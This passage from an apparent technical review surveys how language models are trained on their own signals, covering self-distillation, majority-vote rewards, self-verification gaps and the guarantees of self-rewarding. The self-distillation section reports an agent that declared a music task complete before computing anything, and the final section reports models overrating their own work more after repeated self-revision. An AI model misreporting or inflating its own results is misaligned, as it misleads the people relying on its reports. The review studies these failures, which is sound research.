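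GMAE improved on TTRL by 1.7 to 2.6 points on all four models, and its results varied less between runs. It still scored 1.6 to 5.2 points below training with known answers. Repeating the vote corrects for unlucky samples, but a wrong answer that the model favours will still win most of the repeated votes. Wang and colleagues also tested Co-rewarding, which scored at most 0.7 points above TTRL. GMAE with Co-rewarding's slow teacher did better, reaching 38.0% on Qwen3-8B-Base.

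Other repairs are more selective about which votes to trust. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the leading answer only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to discourage unlikely answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with a tool, which can reject a popular but wrong answer but adds an external signal.

The tests were too short to show whether the repairs prevent collapse or only delay it. SIF ran for 115 updates and GMAE for 211, while He and colleagues' most stable settings lasted about 1,000. Wang and colleagues also chose which version of each model to evaluate by its accuracy on 500 problems with known answers, so the scores in the table leave out any later decline. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues avoided such a choice by fixing the end point at 80 updates in advance. They trained on unlabelled test questions,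 and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained an average of 13.2 points on seven tests, while a small DeepSeek model gained 6.3.

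## How can a model act as its own teacher?

A confidence reward uses only what the model already predicts. Self-distillation gives one copy of the model, the *teacher*, extra information such as a worked solution, called the *privileged context*. It then trains another copy, the *student*, to match the teacher's predictions without that information.

In *context distillation*, an older form, the teacher generates answers with the context in its prompt, and engineers fine-tune the student on those answers without the context. The student therefore learns from text it might never have generated, and isn't trained to continue from its own mistakes. In *on-policy self-distillation* (OPSD), the student generates the answer and the teacher evaluates it token by token.

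### A target for every token

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, use the following procedure:

1. The student reads only the problem and writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the problem, a reference solution and a request to solve the problem in its own way, followed by the student's answer.
3. The teacher writes nothing. The software runs it once over the student's answer and records its prediction for the next token at every position.
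4. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's, while the teacher's weights stay fixed.

The loss is the average divergence between the two sets of predictions:

loss = (1/n) × Σₜ KL( p(· | x, z, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Here x is the problem, z is the privileged context, and y is the student's answer of n tokens. The dot stands for every possible next token. The teacher's prediction comes first and differs from the student's because it depends on z.

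Suppose the student's reply to the angry customer has reached "Your question is", and the privileged context is a critique pointing out that the reply insults the customer:

| Next word | Student | Teacher | Teacher minus student |
|---|---|---|---|
| odd | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| silly | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| fair | 0.20 | 0.65 | +0.45 |

The divergence at this token is 0.30 × log(0.30 / 0.50) + 0.05 × log(0.05 / 0.30) + 0.65 × log(0.65 / 0.20) = 0.52. The last column shows how strongly training raises or lowers each word's score, which the model then converts into a probability. "Fair" gains the most, even if the student wrote "silly".

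For a 1,000-token answer, GRPO yields a single advantage, whereas OPSD yields a full set of target probabilities at every position, even when every attempt at the problem has failed. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026), a model had to write a function returning all numbers from 1 to n. After the feedback "Don't include n", the teacher's probabilities differed from the student's mainly at the tokens that set the end of the range.

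A dense signal can still be wrong. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VASPO* that the teacher favours tokens that suit a writer who has seen the solution, and that the student may be unable to continue from them.

OPSD falls between self-guided and externally guided generation. The model computes the token-level signal itself, but the privileged context often comes from outside. Zhao and colleagues used solutions from a dataset that a more powerful model had helped create. Hübotter and colleagues' method, SDPO, uses error messages and the model's own successful attempts, but a program test or a known answer determines which attempts succeeded.

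### First results against verifiers

Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy on three competitions, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, with 30 problems each.

| Model | Start | Fine-tuning on the solutions | GRPO, best | OPSD, 100 updates | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
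| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

OPSD clearly beat GRPO on the smallest model. On the other two models, its lead of less than a point depends on choosing the best result for each competition. Its advantage in token use is much larger. OPSD used one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each.

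Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, and SDPO's answers were less than a third as long as GRPO's.

In a separate comparison on the coding problems, the student reached 39.9% when the teacher received only error messages and other test output, 42.6% when it received only a successful attempt, and 48.3% when it received both. SDPO also depended on the model's ability to use such feedback. Its advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

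### New problems and other subjects

The coding experiment trained and evaluated the model on the same problems, although it withheld half of each problem's tests during training. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, therefore divided the problems into two equal sets and trained on only one. They ran each method four times for 200 updates. The table shows the change in accuracy on the other set, in percentage points:

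| Model | SDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO gained 17 to 18 points on the training problems, even on tests it had not seen. It had learned working programs for those problems, but not skills that carried over to new ones. SDPO was ahead on the training problems after 80 updates, about where the original comparison ended, but GRPO overtook it on both Qwen models after about 160.

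The science results held up better, because Hübotter and colleagues had kept separate test questions. In Adhinarta and colleagues' experiment, SDPO and GRPO had similar average scores on new questions from the training domain, 66.1% and 67.0%. But training with SDPO on one science subject lowered average accuracy in the other domains by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

Overfitting is less of a problem when the aim is to solve one particular question. Hübotter and colleagues also ran SDPO on single coding questions that the starting model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to have the same chance of finding a solution. GRPO can't help until one attempt succeeds.

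### Does the solution matter?

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the teacher, unlike the student, was given the solution and ran in Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. The student answered directly during training but was evaluated in thinking mode. An improvement could therefore come from the solution or from the teacher's way of reasoning.

Adhinarta and colleagues separated the two by giving the teacher the right solution, no solution, or a solution to a different problem. These are Qwen3-8B's average scores on the same three competitions:

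| Teacher | Context | Student evaluated with thinking | Student evaluated without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 63.1% | 19.3% |
| Thinking | Right solution | 65.0% | 33.1% |
| Thinking | None | 65.3% | 44.6% |
| Thinking | Another problem's solution | 65.1% | 33.2% |
| Not thinking | Right solution | 64.6% | 19.5% |
| Not thinking | None | 64.5% | 20.4% |
| Not thinking | Another problem's solution | 64.9% | 19.1% |

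With thinking turned on, every version of the student gained about 2 points, whatever the teacher saw. With thinking turned off, the student made large gains only if the teacher had been thinking, and the gains were largest when the teacher saw no solution. The student had learned to reason at length in the mode meant for direct answers. Across four model sizes, a thinking teacher made these answers 2.7 to 5.8 times as long, and up to 70% of them contained a stray marker that normally ends a block of thinking. According to Adhinarta and colleagues, *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also traces OPSD's gains to this transfer between modes.

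Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found that the content of the reference solution had a small effect. They wrote or extracted six versions of the solution to each of 5,319 problems, all ending in the same answer and ranging from the bare answer to a full chain of reasoning averaging 4,916 tokens. After 100 updates, Qwen3-1.7B had gained 1.8 points with no reference, 1.7 with a wrong answer, 2.4 with the right answer, 3.1 with a polished solution and 2.4 with the full reasoning. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over no reference was not statistically significant after correction for testing six versions.

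Two other results suggest that the reference's content can matter. Replacing a polished solution or a list of key steps with one for another problem lowered accuracy by about 2 points, though each comparison used a single training run. With SmolLM3-3B, a small model from another family, accuracy after 50 updates was 2 points higher with the full reasoning as a reference than with no reference. By 100 updates, its accuracy had fallen below its starting level with or without a reference.

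The Qwen model improved most on problems it had never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time when thinking. This happened both with and without a reference. The pattern fits the explanation that OPSD mostly makes an existing ability easier to use.

If a reference helps a self-teacher, a short one may be enough. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, compared full solutions averaging 657 tokens with hints of 18 to 39 tokens. The hints named a strategy, described the problem in general terms or gave only its category. The best hint beat the full solution by 1.4 points on Qwen3-4B and 1.6 on Qwen3-8B, while the final answer alone came within 0.2 points of it. On Qwen3-1.7B, the full solution did best. These figures use the best result on each competition, but the two more general kinds of hint also beat the full solution on average across three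 runs of each larger model. In all these runs, a thinking teacher supervised a student that answered directly, so the comparison shows which context is better but not how much of the total gain came from context.

The full solution also changed the teacher's predictions the most, but it didn't produce the best student at the two larger sizes. A large divergence between teacher and student doesn't mean that the teacher's guidance is useful.

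Adhinarta and colleagues tested the advice more directly by comparing OPSD's first update with the direction that would raise rewards on new problems. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, GRPO's update scored +0.12, while the six OPSD versions scored between −0.16 and −0.17. Yet OPSD with a thinking teacher later produced large gains when the model answered without thinking, so the first update's score is a poor guide to the result of a full training run.

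### When the student thinks at length

In the results so far, the students answered directly during training. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five models on their own thinking instead, and all five became less accurate on the three competitions. Qwen3-8B fell from 63.5% to 57.8%, and Qwen3-1.7B from 37.2% to 30.8%.

Two controls suggest that combining thinking with privileged context causes the damage. In the first, Qwen3-4B fell from 59.1% to 53.2% when it trained on its thinking, but stayed at 59.0% when it trained on direct answers. In the second, Qwen3-8B taught Qwen3-1.7B, which rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher was shown no solution but fell to 35.0% when the teacher was shown one. Both runs limited training answers to 4,096 tokens, so that limit can't explain the difference. Showing the teacher only the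 final answer did less damage, which fits the argument in the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) that context is riskier when it reveals more of the solution.

Kaur and colleagues suggest that a teacher model that has the solution rarely needs words like "wait" or "maybe", so it assigns them lower probability. The student then learns to stop exploring, even though it still has to find the solution itself. The trained models wrote fewer of these words. They matched or beat the original models when limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but usually did worse when allowed more than 32,000. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise found that Qwen3-1.7B's performance losses coincided with a sharp drop in exploratory reasoning.

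Zhang and colleagues confirmed the drop in accuracy but questioned this explanation. Qwen and SmolLM3 both became more accurate when trained on short, direct answers and less accurate when trained on long thinking, yet the teacher discouraged words such as "wait" in both settings. When the researchers removed or reduced the training loss at those words while training Qwen on direct answers, the model used them about as often as before and became no more accurate.

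Encouraging reconsideration may work better than simply no longer discouraging it. In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) shift the teacher's hidden states while it evaluates the student's answer. One shift favours reconsideration, and the other suppresses references to the solution, because students had started to cite solutions they had never seen. Their students reconsidered about as often as the original model and were more accurate than students trained with ordinary OPSD. Since the method makes both changes, the improvement can't be credited to reconsideration alone.

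### Other uses of the privileged context

Copying a better-informed teacher is especially risky for agents, because they act on their conclusions. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a music task in which the teacher had an instruction to fetch a list of recommendations and count the artists. The trained agent no longer had the instruction, but it still finished in two confident steps, as the teacher would have. It fetched playlists instead of recommendations, declared the task complete before computing anything, and submitted a variable that had no value. In the worst case, such agents performed worse than the untrained model.

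Su and colleagues therefore use the privileged context to produce better attempts, not as a target to imitate. When most attempts at a task fail, another model reads them along with a reference solution and writes a short instruction. The agent tries again with the instruction in its prompt, and GRPO trains it on the new attempts with the instruction still included. When the agents were tested without the instructions, this training raised average scores by 7% to 58% relative to plain GRPO across two benchmarks and three models.

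Wu and colleagues instead give the solution to PPO's second model, which estimates how likely the student is to succeed. The teacher can only strengthen or weaken some of the resulting updates by up to 20%, and can't reverse them. On six mathematics benchmarks, their method beat ordinary PPO by 2.6 points on a Qwen model and 1.8 on an OLMo model, while plain OPSD lowered both models' average scores. In this method and in Su and colleagues', a verifier still determines which answers earn a reward.

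### A solution chosen by vote

*On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes U-OPSD, a method that needs no outside solution. U-OPSD samples eight answers to each problem and takes a majority vote. If at least half agree, the teacher gets the longest agreeing answer as context, and the student trains on the answers that disagreed. The software skips problems on which fewer than half of the answers agree or all eight do.

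The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. GRPO and OPSD used known answers or solutions, while TTRL and U-OPSD did not.

| Model and mode | Start | GRPO | OPSD | TTRL | U-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct answers | 41.0% | 45.9% | 46.3% | 41.8% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, direct answers | 43.6% | 45.4% | 52.0% | 43.5% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 74.9% | 76.4% | 76.2% | 75.8% | 77.1% |
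| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 76.1% | 76.9% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 78.0% |

U-OPSD's gains on direct answers are much larger than those of TTRL, which uses its majority votes only as rewards. This suggests that a response that agrees with the majority is more useful as a text to learn from than as a source of rewards. The reasoning in that text seems essential, because Qwen3-8B ended below its starting accuracy when the teacher saw only the winning final answer.

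For direct answers, the teacher didn't think either, so the student can't have copied a thinking mode. This is hard to reconcile with Adhinarta and colleagues' experiment, in which a non-thinking teacher with the right solution left Qwen3-8B's direct accuracy on the three competitions almost unchanged, at 19.5% compared with 19.3%. When Li and colleagues ran ordinary OPSD, the average for the same competitions rose from 21.5% to 29.4%. Giving the teacher an agreeing answer to a different problem would help show whether U-OPSD's gains depend on the content of the answer.

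U-OPSD's lead over ordinary OPSD is also uncertain. The researchers report the best of several checkpoints and have not yet repeated the runs to measure random variation. For Qwen3-8B, they report 54.3% in the main comparison but 57.1% for the default settings in a later test. This 2.8-point difference is larger than the lead.

The method meets this report's definition of self-guided, but "without any supervision" overstates its independence. People still supplied the 30,000 problems, and the vote works only if software can compare final answers. In a check of 64 training problems, 94% produced a clear enough vote, and 86.7% of the winning answers were correct. In the other 13.3% of those cases, the teacher's privileged context was a wrong solution the model had written.

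## Why can a model's own signal improve it?

U-OPSD, TTRL and self-rewarding all train a model on something it has already computed. It isn't obvious why this should help, since a model that can recognise the better answer could presumably have given it in the first place. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, relate this puzzle to the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that self-training can't create information the model lacks. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) raises the same objection and gives the usual reply that recognising an error can be easier than avoiding it.

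### Choosing the better of two answers

Solving a Sudoku requires searching through many possibilities, while checking a solution takes a single pass over the grid. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a checker can also produce answers by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the advantage of checking is that it avoids the computation needed for this search. A judge that is only roughly right still raises average quality, but it can't guarantee that any particular answer is correct.

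Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time. In two independent attempts, both are right with probability 0.25, both are wrong with probability 0.25, and one of each occurs with probability 0.5. The judge makes a difference only in the mixed pairs. If it picks the right answer from such a pair with probability q, then

accuracy of the chosen answer = 0.25 + 0.5q

Suppose a model answers a question twice, independently, with a 50% chance of being right each time, and then picks one of the two answers. Let q be the probability that it picks correctly when exactly one answer is right. Guessing gives a q of 0.5 and leaves accuracy at 50%. A q of 0.7 raises accuracy to 60%, and perfect judgment raises it to 75%, while a q of 0.4 lowers it to 45%. Accuracy improves only when q exceeds 0.5, and the model needs no new facts to improve. If each answer is right with probability p, the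 gain is 2p(1 − p)(q − 0.5). When p is 0.9, a q of 0.7 adds less than 4 points, because pairs with exactly one right answer are rarer.

The attempts at a question also have to differ in correctness. A model can score 50% by always solving half the questions and always failing the other half. It then never produces both a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same question, so no judge can help it improve.

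*Self-critiquing models* used best-of-two selection to compare how well models judge answers with how well they write them. The models were better at judging, except on tasks they couldn't do at all, although these judges had learned from labelled examples. Even a weak judge can help when there are more candidates. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), choosing among 4,096 answers with a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality gave 50.2% of the gain from a perfect judge. The simulation kept that correlation fixed, but a model trained against a real judge tends to produce answers that the judge overrates.

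### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this reasoning into a measurement. A model writes many answers, judges each one, and keeps those it rates highly. The *generation-verification gap* is

gap = accuracy of the kept answers − accuracy of all answers

If five of ten answers to a question are right, and the judge keeps four right ones and two wrong ones, accuracy rises from 50% to 67%, a gap of 17 points. A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap. They divide the gain on each question by the largest gain possible, then average over the questions. For the question above, the result is 16.7 / 50 = 0.33.

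This measures the judge before any retraining, which matters because retraining can raise scores in other ways. In one experiment, two models gained more from training than the gap allowed because they had learned to put their answers in the required format.

Song and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 answers per question. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every way of judging. When models reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining. The absolute gap showed no such trend. The results for Qwen-2 on two other tasks show how much the gap depends on the subject:

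| Model size | Factual questions: accuracy | Factual questions: gap | 4 × 4 Sudoku: accuracy | 4 × 4 Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Filtering roughly tripled the largest model's Sudoku accuracy, to about 26%, but didn't improve the smaller models. Even if a task is easy to check in principle, a model benefits only if it can carry out the check. Song and colleagues suspect that most models had seen examples of checking mathematics in pretraining but few of checking Sudoku.

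Repeated filtering and retraining also shrinks the gap. On school mathematics, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) describes this with a differential equation in which the gap drives improvement and the model's answers improve faster than its judging. Under those assumptions, a model that starts with a larger gap ends up better.

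Other researchers found almost no gap. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had models pick the best of their own answers and compared the result with a random pick. In 54 of 56 tests, covering mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and instructions, the chosen answers were not significantly better. When the models' picks replaced random ones, Llama-2-70B's score on school mathematics rose from 44.0% to 46.2%, while Llama-2-7B's score on trivia fell from 37.1% to 20.2%. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the gap is zero, and several of the differences were small but positive. Song and colleagues' gaps on mathematics were also often only a few points, so the two studies' results differ less than their titles suggest.

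It is less clear whether stronger models judge themselves better. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which includes models trained to reason, found little gain from self-verification on any task. Stronger models were less useful as judges of their own answers but more useful as judges of other model families' answers. Song and colleagues' upward trend came from base models only, so it may not hold for the models people use.

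### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

Song and colleagues argued that their result on factual questions arose because a model either learned a fact or didn't, so a judge has nothing to add. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) did find a gap between recognizing facts and recalling them. They trained eight open models on sentences about invented facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. With enough training the gap usually closed, but further training on unrelated facts reopened it because recall faded faster than recognition.

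The same pattern appears in much larger models. GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If those two judgments are independent, then given one correct and one wrong score, it accepts only the correct one 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Settling the remaining cases by a coin toss gives a q of 0.84. By the formula above, best-of-two would then raise accuracy from 50% to 67%.

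That estimate is probably too high for self-improvement. The researchers supplied the candidate scores, but a self-guided method has to judge the model's own mistakes, which the model already finds plausible. The model may also repeat the same wrong score on every attempt, leaving no mixed pairs. Song and colleagues tested models on the models' own answers, so both results can be correct.

Recognition can also fail after a fact changes. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on an updated fact, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well. A model in that state can't judge which answer is current.

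### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They call training *sharpening* if it moves probability towards the answers that the model itself rates most highly. The rating could come from a written judgment, a majority vote or a measure of confidence. Their proofs use the simplest rating, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole answer.

A model may not write the answer that scores highest by this measure, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose a reply to the angry customer starts with "You" with probability 0.6 and "Please" with probability 0.4. After "You", two endings are equally likely, so each complete reply has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. After "Please", one ending has a probability of 0.9, which gives that reply a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The most likely reply starts with "Please", but greedy decoding, which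 picks the most likely token at each step, starts with "You". Calculating the probability of a given reply is easy, but finding the most likely reply can take an impractically long search. Huang and colleagues treat this hard-to-find answer as a form of hidden knowledge.

They analyse two ways of training a model to produce it directly. One samples many answers to each prompt and fine-tunes on the likeliest. The other uses reinforcement learning with the log-probability as the reward. With a drift penalty of strength β, the best possible result is

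new p(y | x) ∝ old p(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

When β is 1, this squares the probability of each whole answer and then rescales, much as a temperature of 0.5 does for each token. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) calls the result a power distribution. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) draws answers from such a distribution without any training. Its single-attempt accuracy on reasoning tasks was about as high as that of a model trained with reinforcement learning.

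The proofs depend on several assumptions:

- **Coverage.** The model must already produce its top answer reasonably often. If that answer has a probability of 0.01, it takes about 100 samples on average to see it once. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the average of 1 / p(top answer). A reinforcement learning method that deliberately explores can avoid this cost, but only for models with additional mathematical structure.
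- **Capacity.** The model must be able to represent the sharpened distribution.
- **Margin.** For the reinforcement learning version, the top answer must be more likely than the runner-up by a fixed factor. Otherwise the reward barely distinguishes them.
- **Quality.** The theorems show that a model can learn to give its most likely answer. They leave open whether that answer is any good.

Experiments only partly support the last assumption. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question and kept the most likely one. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, but beat greedy decoding for only some. Fine-tuning Phi3.5-Mini on the selected answers raised its accuracy on MATH by 19% relative to greedy decoding, but by less than 2% on GSM8K. Selection sometimes made results worse, either because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative or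 because the most likely answers were short and left out the reasoning. Dividing the log-probability by the answer's length, or taking a majority vote, usually worked better. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, also report limited gains from sharpening on mathematics, and argue that even its best possible outcome can be bad.

### Agreement across questions

Sharpening treats every question separately, but a model's answers can support or contradict one another. A model might say in one conversation that the Danube is longer than the Rhine, and in another that the Rhine is longer. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines coherence as the joint probability of all the model's answers, with each answer predicted from the ones before it. Its algorithm repeatedly picks a question and draws a new answer to it, given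 the current answers to the rest. The contradictory river answers make the set improbable, so one of them is likely to change.

Which answer changes depends on what the model learned in pretraining, and Qiu and colleagues attribute the missing supervision to that learning. They prove that this kind of regularisation gives the best lower bound on worst-case accuracy when the pretrained model is the closest available approximation to the process that generates correct answers. If the pretrained model is systematically wrong about a subject, the most coherent set of answers can also be wrong.

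*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises a related theorem with the same limit, about models that should give matching answers to a question and its paraphrase. Moving to the nearest consistent model brings the original strictly closer to the ideal one, provided the ideal model is consistent. Since consistency is the only condition, the same step should also bring the original closer to models that are consistently wrong.

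### What the guarantees for self-rewarding prove

Huang and colleagues analyse a single round of training. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to repeated rounds, in which each new model supplies the next reward. In every round, the current model writes pairs of answers, and a DPO-style method trains it on the difference between their log-probabilities.

Their measure of a poor start is κ₀, the average over prompts of 1 / p(favourite answer), where the favourite is the answer that the starting model considers most likely. A model that spreads its probability over a thousand answers has a κ₀ near 1,000. One round of training fails on a prompt if the new model still gives its favourite answer a probability of one half or less. Fu and colleagues prove that, in the hardest cases, the failure rate after one round is at least of the order of √(κ₀ / n),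 where n is the number of training pairs. (This leaves out a factor for the complexity of the model class.)

After T rounds, the share of prompts on which the model gives its favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

1 / (γδ√n) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2) ]

Here c is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that answer and the second most likely. The bound shrinks with 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many pairs per round. The second term in the brackets, which contains the effect of the starting model, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a poor starting model.

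The formula supports a weaker conclusion. The definition of c includes the starting model, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c and the second term is never larger than the first, so removing the second term entirely can at most halve the bound. A poor starting model also makes c small, which keeps the first term large no matter how many rounds follow.

For long answers, c can be extremely small. A 200-token answer with an average probability of 0.95 per token has a total probability of about 0.000035. The bound then guarantees little until n, the number of pairs per round, is well above 1/c, which is about 28,500. For a 1,000-token answer with the same average, 1/c is about 2 × 10^22.

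More fundamentally, the theorem shows that the final model concentrates on its own most probable answer, not that this answer is correct. With exact updates, each round raises the probabilities to a power, which never changes their order, so if the most probable answer is wrong at the start, it remains the most probable.

The reward also differs from the judges in most self-rewarding systems. In Yuan and colleagues' system, the model judges answers with a rubric and is trained on human rankings, so it can prefer an answer it was unlikely to write. The two rewards can also have opposite effects on length, since log-probability favours short answers, while Yuan and colleagues' model more than doubled the length of its answers. The guarantees fit confidence-based training more closely, but only when it rewards the probability of the whole answer.

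### Do models know when they are right?

All these explanations depend on the model's ratings tracking correctness. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested this on models with up to 52 billion parameters. A model answered a question, then read its answer back and chose between "True" and "False". The largest model's answers were correct much more often when it gave "True" a probability above one half, and this difference grew with model size. The probabilities matched success rates well only when the prompt included worked examples. The model also judged answers better, especially short ones, when it saw several of its other attempts at the question.

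Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would succeed. The labels came from checking 30 attempts per question against known answers. The table shows how often the largest model gave a higher score to a question it could usually answer than to one it couldn't, where guessing would give 0.5:

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and code |
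|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Self-knowledge learned from trivia carried over well to arithmetic but poorly to the other three tasks. A model can also score well by recognising hard questions, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question. *Self-critiquing models* used best-of-two partly for this reason. It found that larger models criticised their own summaries better, even though those summaries were harder to fault. On summaries and logic puzzles, the models were better at telling that an answer was poor than at explaining why, so written critiques can understate what a model is able to detect.

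Measurements on recent models suggest that much of this self-knowledge is general. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) tested 20 frontier models on six benchmarks. The models' confidence mostly followed a shared sense of which questions are hard for language models and carried little information about each model's particular strengths. On three of the benchmarks, a simple classifier using surface features of a model's reasoning about its confidence did at least as well as the model's own yes-or-no verdict.

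Confidence is even less reliable on problems at the limit of what models can do. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling. It estimated its chances at 61.7% on average and succeeded on 10.3%. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its estimates, was 0.351. An estimate of 10.3% for every conjecture would have scored about 0.09. Some of the overconfidence may come from the selection, because a model that picks its most promising problems also picks those it has overestimated most. An overconfident model can still compare its own answers, because if every estimate is too high by the same amount, the better answer still ranks first.

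### Existing ability and new information

If self-training only makes good answers easier to reach, a model should do better on its first attempt but gain little when it has many attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Song and colleagues found that over repeated rounds of self-training, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. The model had become more reliable on some problems but had lost the correct answers it used to produce occasionally on others.

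Training with outside checks can have the same effect. In a small experiment in *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), reinforcement learning with checked answers raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points, but the original model solved more problems within 64 attempts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a counterexample. After 1,000 training steps with its method, Qwen3-4B solved three AIME 2025 problems that neither the original model nor a GRPO-trained version had solved. The original model also assigned very low probability to the new solutions. Three problems is a small sample, but the result suggests that rewarding correct answers can enable a model to solve problems it practically couldn't before.

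The data-processing inequality allows some of this even without an outside check, because it limits information, not computation. The clues of a Sudoku determine its solution, so a model that finds the solution by search and then trains on it can learn to give an answer it couldn't give before. But a model can't recover a winning lottery number by judging its own answers if the number left no trace in its training data. Davidson and colleagues included past winning numbers in their tests, and recent models often could neither produce nor verify them.

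## How do self-guided loops go wrong?

When a model scores its own answers, one mistaken belief can affect both the answer and the score. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers are wrong, and its judge misses one error in five on a general test. If the judge's misses are unrelated to the model's mistakes, it accepts about 4 of the wrong answers, but if it misses exactly the errors this model makes, it accepts all 20. The general test wouldn't reveal the difference, because both judges could do equally well on answers written by others. Repeating the loop makes this worse, because it keeps selecting or reinforcing whatever the judge overrates.

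### Rising scores without better work

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, ran a loop much like Self-Refine for up to ten rounds, using six models on translation, concept coverage and mathematics. They measured how far each model overrated its own output:

bias = average of (model's score − true score)

For translations from Yoruba, scores ran from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25. A graduate student scored samples from before and after the ten rounds, which gave these biases:

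| Model | Bias before revision | Bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

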